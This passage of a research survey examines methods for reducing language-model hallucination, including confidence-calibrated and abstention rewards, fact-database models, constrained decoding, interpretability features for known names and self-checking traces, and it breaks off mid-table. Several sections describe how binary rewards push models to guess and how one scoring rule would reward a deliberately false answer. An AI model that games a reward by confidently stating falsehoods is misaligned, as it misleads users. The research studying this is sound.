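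With t = 0.8, a false claim loses 4 points. Suppose a draft has four claims that are each 90 per cent likely to be true and one that is 50 per cent likely. Each of the four has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, and the doubtful one has 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so the draft's expected score is 0.5. Leaving out the doubtful claim raises it to 2. If all five claims are 70 per cent likely to be true, the draft's expected score is −2.5, and a refusal scores higher.

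Piché and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the ranked drafts, for instance by making the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. The finished model answers in a single pass, without the search. On biographies and historical events, a trained Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters made more claims than the 70-billion-parameter version and was at least as accurate. The evaluation used a larger language model with access to Wikipedia to check the claims, but the training did not.

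The model works on its own in the training-only sense, since a judge shapes it only during training. But that judge is the model itself, so it can only penalize guesses that vary from draft to draft. If the model falsely writes in every draft that Ana lives in Oslo, the claim gets a high rating, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reference answers can correct such stable mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with known answers, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as benchmarks do.

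Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives it an expected reward of

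p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, a model that reports this probability has an expected score of 0.36, while one that claims certainty has 0.2. The honest model's expected score is p², which grows with p, so it also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier score with another forecast score can favour false answers. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes confident mistakes without limit. Under it, a model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would average at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It would score higher, exactly 0, by giving an answer certain to be false and stating a confidence of zero.

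Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining two facts. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the relevant ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered 63.0 per cent of such questions correctly, with an average gap of 0.37 between its stated confidence and its accuracy. With RLCR, it answered 62.1 per cent correctly and the gap was 0.03.

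RLCR loses about one correct answer in a hundred and doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers. The expected reward, p², is never negative, so the model never gains by not answering. RLCR does lower the confidence the model states for its wrong answers. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet many users would rather not see its answers.

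A developer can hide answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold, but this would also hide many correct ones. After training, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 69 per cent of the time.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a discriminative add-on. They trained a second model of the same size to judge the answers of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 66 per cent of the time on HotpotQA and 58 per cent on six other datasets, while the figures for RLCR were 69 and 68 per cent. The generator therefore estimated its own reliability at least as well as a separate judge, with half the computation or less. Damani and colleagues suggest that the generator can reuse the internal representations that it used to find the answer. The comparison covers only one small model,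 and all the judges in it learned from the same narrow set of questions.

### Rewarding abstention directly

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Training samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and two say "I don't know". A reward that counts abstentions as failures gives all four −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstentions more likely and errors less likely.

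Since abstaining scores 0, it beats the group's average score exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. The implied confidence target is therefore 50 per cent. A model that follows this reward perfectly will still answer when it is 60 per cent sure, and will get 40 per cent of those questions wrong.

During training, TruthRL uses a verifier to compare each response with a reference answer, so it needs labels then but no judge when the model answers. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. With documents, Llama-3.1-8B got 48.8 per cent of answers right and 43.5 per cent wrong before this training, and 56.6 per cent right and 19.4 per cent wrong afterwards.

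Some of that gain in correct answers would have come from any such training. A version trained with a reward only for accuracy got 60.3 per cent right and 39.5 per cent wrong, and almost never abstained. The three-way reward led to half as many errors as this version, but about four fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so these rewards correspond to confidence targets of 25 and 75 per cent.

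| Reward for abstaining | Implied target | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the target rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the model gave 6.1 fewer correct answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. About 63 per cent of the answers it withheld would have been right, roughly what one would expect if it dropped those with a confidence between 50 and 75 per cent. This suggests that developers can set the threshold through the reward.

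Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 optimizes. The best reward depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model in the bottom row would score 3.1 points per hundred questions and the one in the middle row −1.6.

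### Does the habit carry over to new questions?

A model could learn to abstain on questions that resemble the hard ones in its training data without learning to identify the questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues tested for this by training on CRAG and evaluating on three other sets of factual questions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B without documents. The last column gives the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model abstained. A model that never states a falsehood would score 100 per cent.

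| Test | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Abstentions among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training domain) | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 26% → 73% |
| NaturalQuestions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 12% → 45% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 18% → 72% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 28% → 83% |

The model clearly learned something more general than a list of hard questions, although on NaturalQuestions it still gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained. The loss of correct answers also depends on the model. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained in the same way, its share of correct answers on MuSiQue fell by more than half, from 7.9 to 3.6 per cent.

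All four sets consist of factual questions with short answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, errors fell only from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent, and the model abstained on fewer than one in five of the problems it didn't solve. It solved slightly more problems after the training, but there is little sign that it learned to notice a faulty calculation.

An older method, R-Tuning, did much worse on the same problems. It samples many responses to each training question, 256 in Wei and colleagues' version, and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if none of them is right. The model then learns to imitate these labels. The trained model abstained on 91.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4 per cent, although the original model had solved 83.0 per cent. Abstention training may not be the only cause, because a model that learned to imitate ordinary CRAG answers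 never abstained but still solved only 16.3 per cent.

Stated confidence also transfers imperfectly to new subjects. On six datasets outside its training domain, RLCR's gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, seven times as large as on HotpotQA. This was still much smaller than the original model's gap of 0.40, which ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, increased to 0.46.

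### How often do leading models abstain?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four commercial models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They report each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate. We can calculate the other figures from these two to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
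| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but abstained on about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly and made slightly fewer errors, but it hardly ever abstained. A ranking by accuracy doesn't show this difference in abstention. The smaller GPT-5-mini made fewer errors than any of the four because it abstained so often.

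The models adjusted their answers when the prompt stated the scoring rule, but far too little. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per hundred questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not tune the models, so better prompts might improve these results.

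A later, second-hand result supports the same conclusion. According to Live in the Future, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis measured a record accuracy of 57 per cent for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The same account says that when the model went beyond its knowledge, it was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten. If that means nearly nine tenths of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to almost 40 per cent of all questions and abstained on about 5 per cent. Neither test covers the stronger models released since then.

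Web search can remove much of the need to abstain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5 Thinking gets 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA right when it can search. Since an estimated 3 per cent of the benchmark's items contain errors, this is close to the highest possible score. SimpleQA with search is therefore a poor test of whether a model can recognize when it lacks an answer, an ability it still needs when a search finds nothing.

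## Can a generator be restricted to statements it has a source for?

With web search, a model needs to answer "I don't know" less often, but an ordinary model can still ignore the search results. Some researchers have therefore built generators that copy or look up facts instead of recalling them. In small models, this has roughly doubled or tripled the share of supported claims. Most claims in the biographies these models write are still unsupported, because the restriction covers only the words the model looks up.

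### Copy mechanisms and nearest neighbours

Early neural summarizers often got names and numbers wrong. In the mid-2010s, researchers responded with copy mechanisms, which mix two distributions at each step, one over the network's vocabulary and one over the words of the source document:

p(w) = g · p_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · p_copy(w)

Suppose the document places Ana in Rome and g is 0.3. If the vocabulary distribution gives "Oslo" 0.5 and "Rome" 0.2, and the copy distribution gives "Rome" 0.9, the mixture gives "Rome" 0.69 and "Oslo" 0.15. Copying makes the error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

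The nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the same limitation. It searches a large store of text for contexts similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into a standard language model's prediction.

### Training a model not to memorize facts

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) discourage the model from memorizing facts. They represent each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769". GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A second model flagged badly formed or unsupported entries, and a third annotated a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

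In the annotated corpus, the sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a database query just before the date. The query names the entity and the relation, and the value from the database follows it. Then the original sentence continues, so the date appears twice in a row. The training loss is

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that ends the lookup, and 1 for every other token. The model gains nothing by predicting the date the first time. It does gain by writing the right query and by repeating the date once the database has supplied it.

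To answer a question, the trained model writes until it produces a lookup marker followed by an entity and a relation. A program compares this query with the stored facts, using vectors that represent their meanings, and inserts the value of the closest match, or the word "unknown" if the similarity is below 0.6. The model then continues writing.

This design removes much of the pressure to guess behind Kalai and Vempala's bound. A standard model has to spread probability over birthdays it hasn't seen, whereas this one only has to predict that a query about a birthday comes next. Nobody labels false statements and no component judges the answers, so the model comes close to being on its own in the strict sense. But it has only learned to copy the date it receives, so it can still write a different one or state a date without looking it up.

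### Factual precision and fluency

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with standard ones of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text. The table shows the results for a model with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual statement, and in this version of PopQA, it answers questions about obscure entities.

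| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited-memory, 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Limited-memory, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

The small model nearly matches Llama 2 on two of the tests, but Llama 2 had no database. A fairer comparison, with the standard model, shows a large gain on biographies and obscure entities. Without the database, the limited-memory model does worse than the standard one, which suggests that training moved facts out of its parameters. It still completes 38.5 per cent of the T-REx statements, so it must have memorized or inferred some of them.

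An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), gives details that make the gains look less impressive. The 382-million-parameter model made about 34 claims per biography, only about 11 of them supported. The researchers also raised the score of the token that starts a lookup by 5, which multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150. Without this change, the model would presumably have looked up fewer facts. On T-REx, the correct word appeared among the first five words of the answer more often than with the standard model, but the first token was right only 0.1 percentage points more often.

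The lookups don't seem to harm fluency. It is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Perplexity fell from 7.7 to 6.3 with lookups, and would have fallen to 5.2 if every lookup had been correct. These figures slightly overstate the model's performance, because they leave out the query tokens and the researchers made the model start each lookup at the right place. When the query tokens are included, perplexity with correct lookups is 6.1. The models also did about as well as standard ones on five tests of language understanding.

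### Inserting the fact directly

A later design, described in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes the chance to miscopy a value. The model emits a marker where a fact belongs. The program then uses the model's internal activations at that point as a query to search an index of phrases, and inserts the closest match directly into the text. The Wikipedia index holds about 240 million phrases, each linked to its source document. Queries can draw on all the preceding text, and facts don't have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value.

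A 360-million-parameter model of this kind answered 21.2 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, compared with 0.3 per cent for a standard model trained on the same text. A version trained on more text reached 21.7 per cent, which Feldman and colleagues point out is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. But SimpleQA Verified was designed to measure knowledge stored in a model's parameters, so this compares a model that has a database with one that relies only on its parameters.

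The 360-million-parameter model's FactScore rose from 10.0 to 34.2 per cent, so about two thirds of its claims still had no support. With the database switched off, it scored 18.7 per cent, well above the standard model. Perhaps a model that hasn't memorized specific facts makes vaguer claims, which are easier to support.

Most errors on PopQA occurred because the system retrieved the wrong phrase. Fewer occurred because it didn't look anything up, and it rarely misused a correct phrase. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. So these models still have to detect when an answer requires a lookup, much as a model that abstains has to detect when it lacks a fact.

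Both designs build their database from the training text. *KARLA* (2026) instead trains a model to query a knowledge base that the user already has, which suits a company with its own records.

### Allowing only words that the source contains

Developers can also enforce the restriction while the model writes. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) stores the paths of a knowledge graph in a trie, a tree in which each branch is a permitted continuation. At every step, the program sets the probability of tokens outside the permitted branches to zero and rescales the probabilities of the permitted ones. If the graph's only entry about Ana's home is "Ana, lives in, Rome", the model can't complete that path with "Oslo", even if it initially gave the word a high probability. The method works with new graphs without further training.

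The guarantee covers only the path. Suppose the graph states that Ana works for a shipping firm and that the firm is in Oslo, but doesn't state where she lives. The model can write both facts correctly and then conclude that she lives in Oslo. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) lifts the constraint after each complete fact so that the model can write ordinary text, which can include such a conclusion.

Requiring verbatim quotes leaves a similar gap. FullCite, the system in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), has the model write a claim, then the identifier of a document, and then a quote from it. In one version, a program restricts the quote to tokens that continue a passage of that document, so the quote is always genuine, but nothing restricts the claim before it.

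*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often quotes supported the clinical claims they were attached to, counting only claims with at least one quote that passed a verbatim check. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the support. On a strict standard, the quotes supported 36 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's claims, 62 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's and 79 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. On a lenient standard, the figures ranged from 87 to nearly 100 per cent, so the result depends heavily on what counts as support. Long claims were often harder to support. For GPT-5.4-mini, the strict figure fell from 77 per cent for claims of under 25 words to about 52 per cent for those of 35 words or more.

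### Where does Ana live?

Suppose a user asks a limited-memory model where Ana lives, and the database correctly lists Rome. The model writes a query with her name and the relation "residence", and should receive "Rome" and repeat it. But the database lookup accepts approximate matches, so it could return the city of somebody called Anna instead, and the model would give the wrong answer.

If the database wrongly places Ana in Oslo, the model will repeat the error, but this isn't a hallucination under the support definition. As with Coppola's knowledge base, somebody can correct the entry without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a benchmark of invented author profiles. After they deleted 5 per cent of the facts, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on those facts from that of a model that had never seen them. The deletion didn't harm the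 model's other abilities.

If the database has no entry for Ana's home, the program should return "unknown". Zhao and colleagues consider it an advantage that software can detect such failures. But they note in the 2025 version that they hadn't trained the model to respond to "unknown", so it may well continue with a guess. On T-REx, they deliberately let the model answer from its parameters when no entry matched. A developer could instead make the system reply "I don't know" whenever a lookup fails. Feldman and colleagues' system inserts the closest phrase it finds, which could be someone else's city.

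Fourth, one source may place Ana in Rome and another in Oslo. Both limited-memory designs insert a single value, so the user never learns that the sources disagree. The similarity score measures how well an entry fits the query, not how reliable it is.

### What to do about conflicting sources

Coppola objects that basic retrieval must treat its document as ground truth, which is right about a system that reads only one document. But a system can put several conflicting documents into the prompt, so Coppola goes too far in adding that basic retrieval can't store contradictory information and combine it coherently. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, gave a standard model four Wikipedia passages at a time. Basic retrieval lacks a rule for deciding between conflicting documents. In Hintsanen's tests, models often followed one of two contradictory documents unless the prompt told them to abstain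 when the evidence was insufficient.

A probabilistic model could weigh the sources. Suppose Ana lives in either Rome or Oslo, with equal probability. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time names Rome, and an independent one that is right 70 per cent of the time names Oslo. The probability of Rome is then

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

A logical knowledge base could make this calculation, but someone has to supply each source's reliability. The sources would also not be independent if both copied from the same register.

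Limited-memory models address a different conflict between a document and the model's memory. According to Zhao and colleagues, changing a fact in an ordinary retrieval system may require retraining or careful prompting, because the model's parameters also store the old fact. A model that never memorized the fact is less likely to contradict the document.

When two documents disagree, attributing each claim to its source is simpler than choosing between them. FullCite records which document each quote comes from, so a model could report that one register places Ana in Rome and another in Oslo. That report is true even though one of the registers is wrong, but the user still has to decide which one to believe.

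### The argument from meaning

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that language models hallucinate because nothing requires their output to mean the same as a claim for which they have evidence. He treats each sentence as describing a state of the world. A function V assigns 1 to the states that obtain and 0 to the others. The model learns only a distribution f over sentences x, given a corpus C and a prompt P. Because it never observes V, he assumes that

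f(x | C, P, V) = f(x | C, P)

for every possible V. Suppose every sentence in the corpus is true, none of them mentions Cleo's home, and the model writes "Cleo lives in Lima". Two possible worlds can agree on everything in the corpus but differ on where Cleo lives. The model writes the same sentence in both, so it is wrong in one of them, and nothing in the corpus rules out that this is the actual world. True training text therefore doesn't guarantee true output.

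The equation is correct if we hold the corpus fixed, since the same text and training then produce the same model. But the corpus depends on the world. If Ana lived in Oslo, truthful writers would have written "Oslo", and the model would have learned that instead. If she is equally likely to live in Rome or Oslo and the corpus always reports her city correctly, a model that repeats the report carries one bit of information about where she lives, even though it never observed V. The model carries no information about where Cleo lives, because nothing in the text depends on it.

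The theorem shows that a model can be wrong about whatever its corpus leaves open. This is much weaker than the claim that a model's output is unrelated to the truth, and Bouyamourn accepts that it doesn't imply that models always hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't provide an error rate, because the proof gives the same weight to a world where the sun has always risen in the east but rises in the west tomorrow as to one where Cleo lives in Quito. The same reasoning applies to a human scientist, or to any checker that draws conclusions beyond its evidence.

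Bouyamourn also sketches a model that would avoid the problem. One component learns which states of the world obtain, for instance from images, a second learns which sentences describe them, and a third learns which sentences are paraphrases of each other. If the evidence is already text, the model reduces to

f(x | C, P) · 1[x ∈ E]

where E is the set of sentences in the evidence, together with their paraphrases, and the last factor is 1 for sentences in E and 0 for all others. He calls this property evidential closure. If the paraphrases are accurate, the model is faithful to its evidence, and if the evidence is also true, so is everything the model writes.

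A model that can only paraphrase individual source statements can't write conclusions that depend on more than one of them. For example, "Ana lives in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy" together imply that Ana lives in Italy, but the model can't write that because it doesn't paraphrase either statement. Bouyamourn leaves statements that combine several facts to future work. He presents the framework as a conceptual contribution and reports no experiments.

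### Where the constraint becomes a check

Bouyamourn proposes putting the formula into practice with a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. A language model writes a candidate answer, and a program prints it if it belongs to E and otherwise prints "I don't know". Like the Licensing Oracle, this program is a discriminative add-on. A trie also restricts the output to a permitted set, but it is better counted as part of the generator because it acts before the model has written anything to judge.

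The two methods can behave differently even with the same set E. Suppose E contains only "Ana lives in Rome" and "Ben lives in Oslo". The model starts with each name half the time, then gives "Rome" a probability of 0.1 after Ana's name and "Oslo" a probability of 0.8 after Ben's. Its drafts are in E with probability 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so Learn-Babble-Prune prints "I don't know" the other 55 per cent of the time. If the program instead redrew until a draft passed, about 89 per cent of its answers would be about Ben.

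With a trie, half of the answers are about Ana, because the program forces "Rome" after her name. The generator can't answer "I don't know" unless the developer adds that answer to the trie. The output also doesn't show that the model gave 90 per cent of its probability to another city, which could have been a warning that the model or the source is wrong.

A trie can store exact strings, but not every paraphrase of them. If a developer allows the model to paraphrase, some component has to determine whether "Ana's home is in the Italian capital" means the same as "Ana lives in Rome". This is a classification task, and the component that performs it can also make mistakes.

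## Does a generator already contain a discriminator?

A discriminator is harder to recognize inside a generator than when a developer has to add it as a separate program, such as one that decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Language models form internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and developers can train a model to write out a check of its answer before it replies.

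In their proof, Kalai and colleagues turn any generator into a classifier by putting a threshold on its probabilities. That classifier can be useless, as when it rejected every date for the unknown birthday. But some models generate a falsehood even though they contain a signal that could have prevented it.

### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations for a token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often interpret each direction, called a feature, by looking at which texts activate it.

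In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this tool on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they compared how often known and unknown names activated it. A few features separated the two groups well for all four kinds of entity. One responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

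A feature can accompany unfamiliar names without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers changed the model's activations x at the name to

x + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the push. They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Pushing along the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When the researchers instead changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when they pushed along the "known" direction.

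The "known" push reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The pushes were also about twice as large as the activations. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control refusals, but not how much they usually contribute.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any training to refuse, so pretraining on text was enough to produce the features. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training then repurposed them. The model formed the features without labels, although the researchers needed labels to find them. A generator that is on its own in the strict sense can therefore contain a classifier for whether it has facts about a name. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature also reduces attention to the name in later parts of the model that retrieve facts, so it affects generation as well as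 refusal.

### How a familiar name can cause an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism, a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to decline to answer. When a question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the circuit and the model answers. Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, doesn't activate those features, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

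The same failure can occur without any intervention. The model may recognize a name but have no other information about the person. If the "known entity" features still suppress the refusal, the model produces a plausible guess. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed a famous paper on image recognition to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who didn't write it. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined to answer.

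The circuit classifies names, but the user needs a judgement about one fact. If Ana is a minor celebrity whose films the model can list, her name may suppress the refusal even when the user asks where she lives. Making the features harder to activate would prevent some of these errors, but would probably also make the model refuse questions about people it can describe correctly.

Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some interventions also failed. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

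Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separates right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That makes it a weak basis for deciding which answers to withhold, though they tested it only on questions the model had not already declined.

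### The clock that the model invented and then denied

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's descriptions of images with its answers to questions about them. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images, wrote that a clock was mounted on the wall of a room, though there was no clock. When the researchers asked the same model whether the image contained a clock, it answered "No".

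To measure this gap, they had the seven-billion-parameter version describe 500 photographs and compared the objects it named with the dataset's labels. For each invented object, they asked the model whether the object was in the image, and deleted it from the description if the model answered "No". The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0 to 36.0 per cent, and the share of named objects that were invented fell from 14.3 to 9.3 per cent.

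These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model judges more accurately than it generates. About 143 of every 1,000 objects it named were invented. To reduce the invented share to 9.3 per cent, the procedure must have deleted about 55 of them, leaving 88 out of 945. The model therefore rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the invented objects. It did much better on AMBER, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images in general, answering 72.2 per cent correctly. Objects plausible enough for the model to invent may also be unusually hard for it to reject.

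The test also included only questions about objects that the labels had shown to be absent. A model that answered "No" every time would have removed every invented object and scored perfectly. A working system would also have to check real objects, and it would delete from the description any that it wrongly judged to be absent.

### Training on the model's own judgements

Chen and colleagues then used such judgements for training. Their method, OSCAR, writes a description one sentence at a time and explores several candidates at each step. The model scores each candidate by the probability it assigns to "No" when asked whether the sentence mentions anything absent from the image. The program also completes the description from that point and compares its objects with the dataset's labels. If any object is missing from the labels, the completed description gets 0. Otherwise the model gives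 it up to one point for logic, fluency and lack of repetition.

The search gives priority to sentences that lead to high total scores. The program then pairs good descriptions with bad ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce the good ones. After three rounds of search and training, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 49.0 to 27.6 per cent in the smaller model and from 44.8 to 5.4 per cent in the larger one. On AMBER, the share of objects actually present that the smaller model mentioned also fell, from 49.6 to 45.7 per cent.

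The finished model writes a description without a discriminative add-on, so it works on its own if such help is allowed during training. However, the results after one round show that most of the improvement depends on the labels.

| Signals used in the search | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% |
| The model's judgement of each sentence | 45.6% |
| The label check and quality rating | 44.0% |
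| Both | 32.0% |

The model's judgement achieved little alone but removed another 12 percentage points when the labels were also available. A comparison method that Chen and colleagues call self-rewarding, which doesn't use the tree search, reached 38.4 per cent. They write that it used the same hallucination reward but don't specify whether that reward included the labels, so it is unclear how much a model could achieve with its judgement alone.

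Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 descriptions from Qwen3-VL, a newer model that detects more detail, raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions containing hallucinations from 31.2 to 62.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the weaker model learned to guess because it was trained to mention small objects that it couldn't detect. Training on descriptions that OSCAR had selected from the model's own output reduced the share to 15.4 per cent. Using a judge inside the model at least avoids training it to mention details that it can't perceive.

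### Why a second look often doesn't help

The model still had the photograph as input when it answered that there was no clock. A direct question can make a model use visual evidence that it missed while writing a long description. A model without a search tool has no comparable evidence about a birthday missing from its training data.

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. A model that can't tell whether its answer is wrong may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

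Asking a model directly whether it knows something can also fail. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Yet the model has internal features that separate known from unknown entities. Changing the strength of those features shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. A usable signal can therefore exist inside a model without showing up in its answers, so a probe on the activations can catch some errors that a direct question misses.

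### VeriFY's written checks

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check answers in writing. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to produce a verification trace, a short text with a fixed sequence of steps that precedes the reply. The model

1. answers the user's question;
2. writes a related question that tests the answer;
3. answers the related question;
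4. answers the user's question again in light of the result;
5. judges whether its two answers agree, and replies only if they do.

In one training example, the question is who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. The model first answers Dwight D. Eisenhower, then answers Harry S. Truman to a related question about which US leader held office in the year the strip began. In the fourth step, it names Truman again, notes the conflict with its first answer, and responds that it doesn't have enough knowledge to reply. Truman is correct, so the check prevents a false answer but also discards the correct one.

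The training traces came from 87,622 trivia questions with reference answers. The model being trained wrote the answers, while a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the related questions and judged whether the answers agreed. The training set includes only traces in which the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or the first was wrong and the second disagreed.

Because of this selection, whenever the model's answers agree in the training data, they are correct. The researchers discarded traces in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, which would have been useful as warnings. Like the self-rated drafts of Piché and colleagues, the remaining traces therefore don't teach a model to doubt a mistake it makes every time.

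### Why the false steps don't count towards the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning on the Peanuts trace would make every word in it more likely, including the false claim about Eisenhower. VeriFY avoids this by leaving false steps out of the training loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens of steps that contain no falsehood

The false claim stays in the text the model reads, so the model can learn to write "these answers disagree" after seeing Eisenhower and Truman without learning to name Eisenhower in the first place. The reference answers determine which answers to the user's question are false, and two larger models judge the answers to the related question.

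A stricter version, span masking, trains the model only on what follows the last false step. In the Peanuts trace, where only the first answer is false, the model still learns from the related question and everything after it. If the second answer were also false, it would learn only from the final judgement and the refusal.

### What VeriFY costs in correct answers

Altinisik and colleagues tested eight models with two to twelve billion parameters. With span masking, the models gave 34 to 76 per cent fewer wrong answers on TriviaQA, but also 1.1 to 6.0 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, depending on the model.

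The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and on HotpotQA, which did not. Knowledge probing is a simpler method that trains a model to refuse the questions it originally got wrong.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
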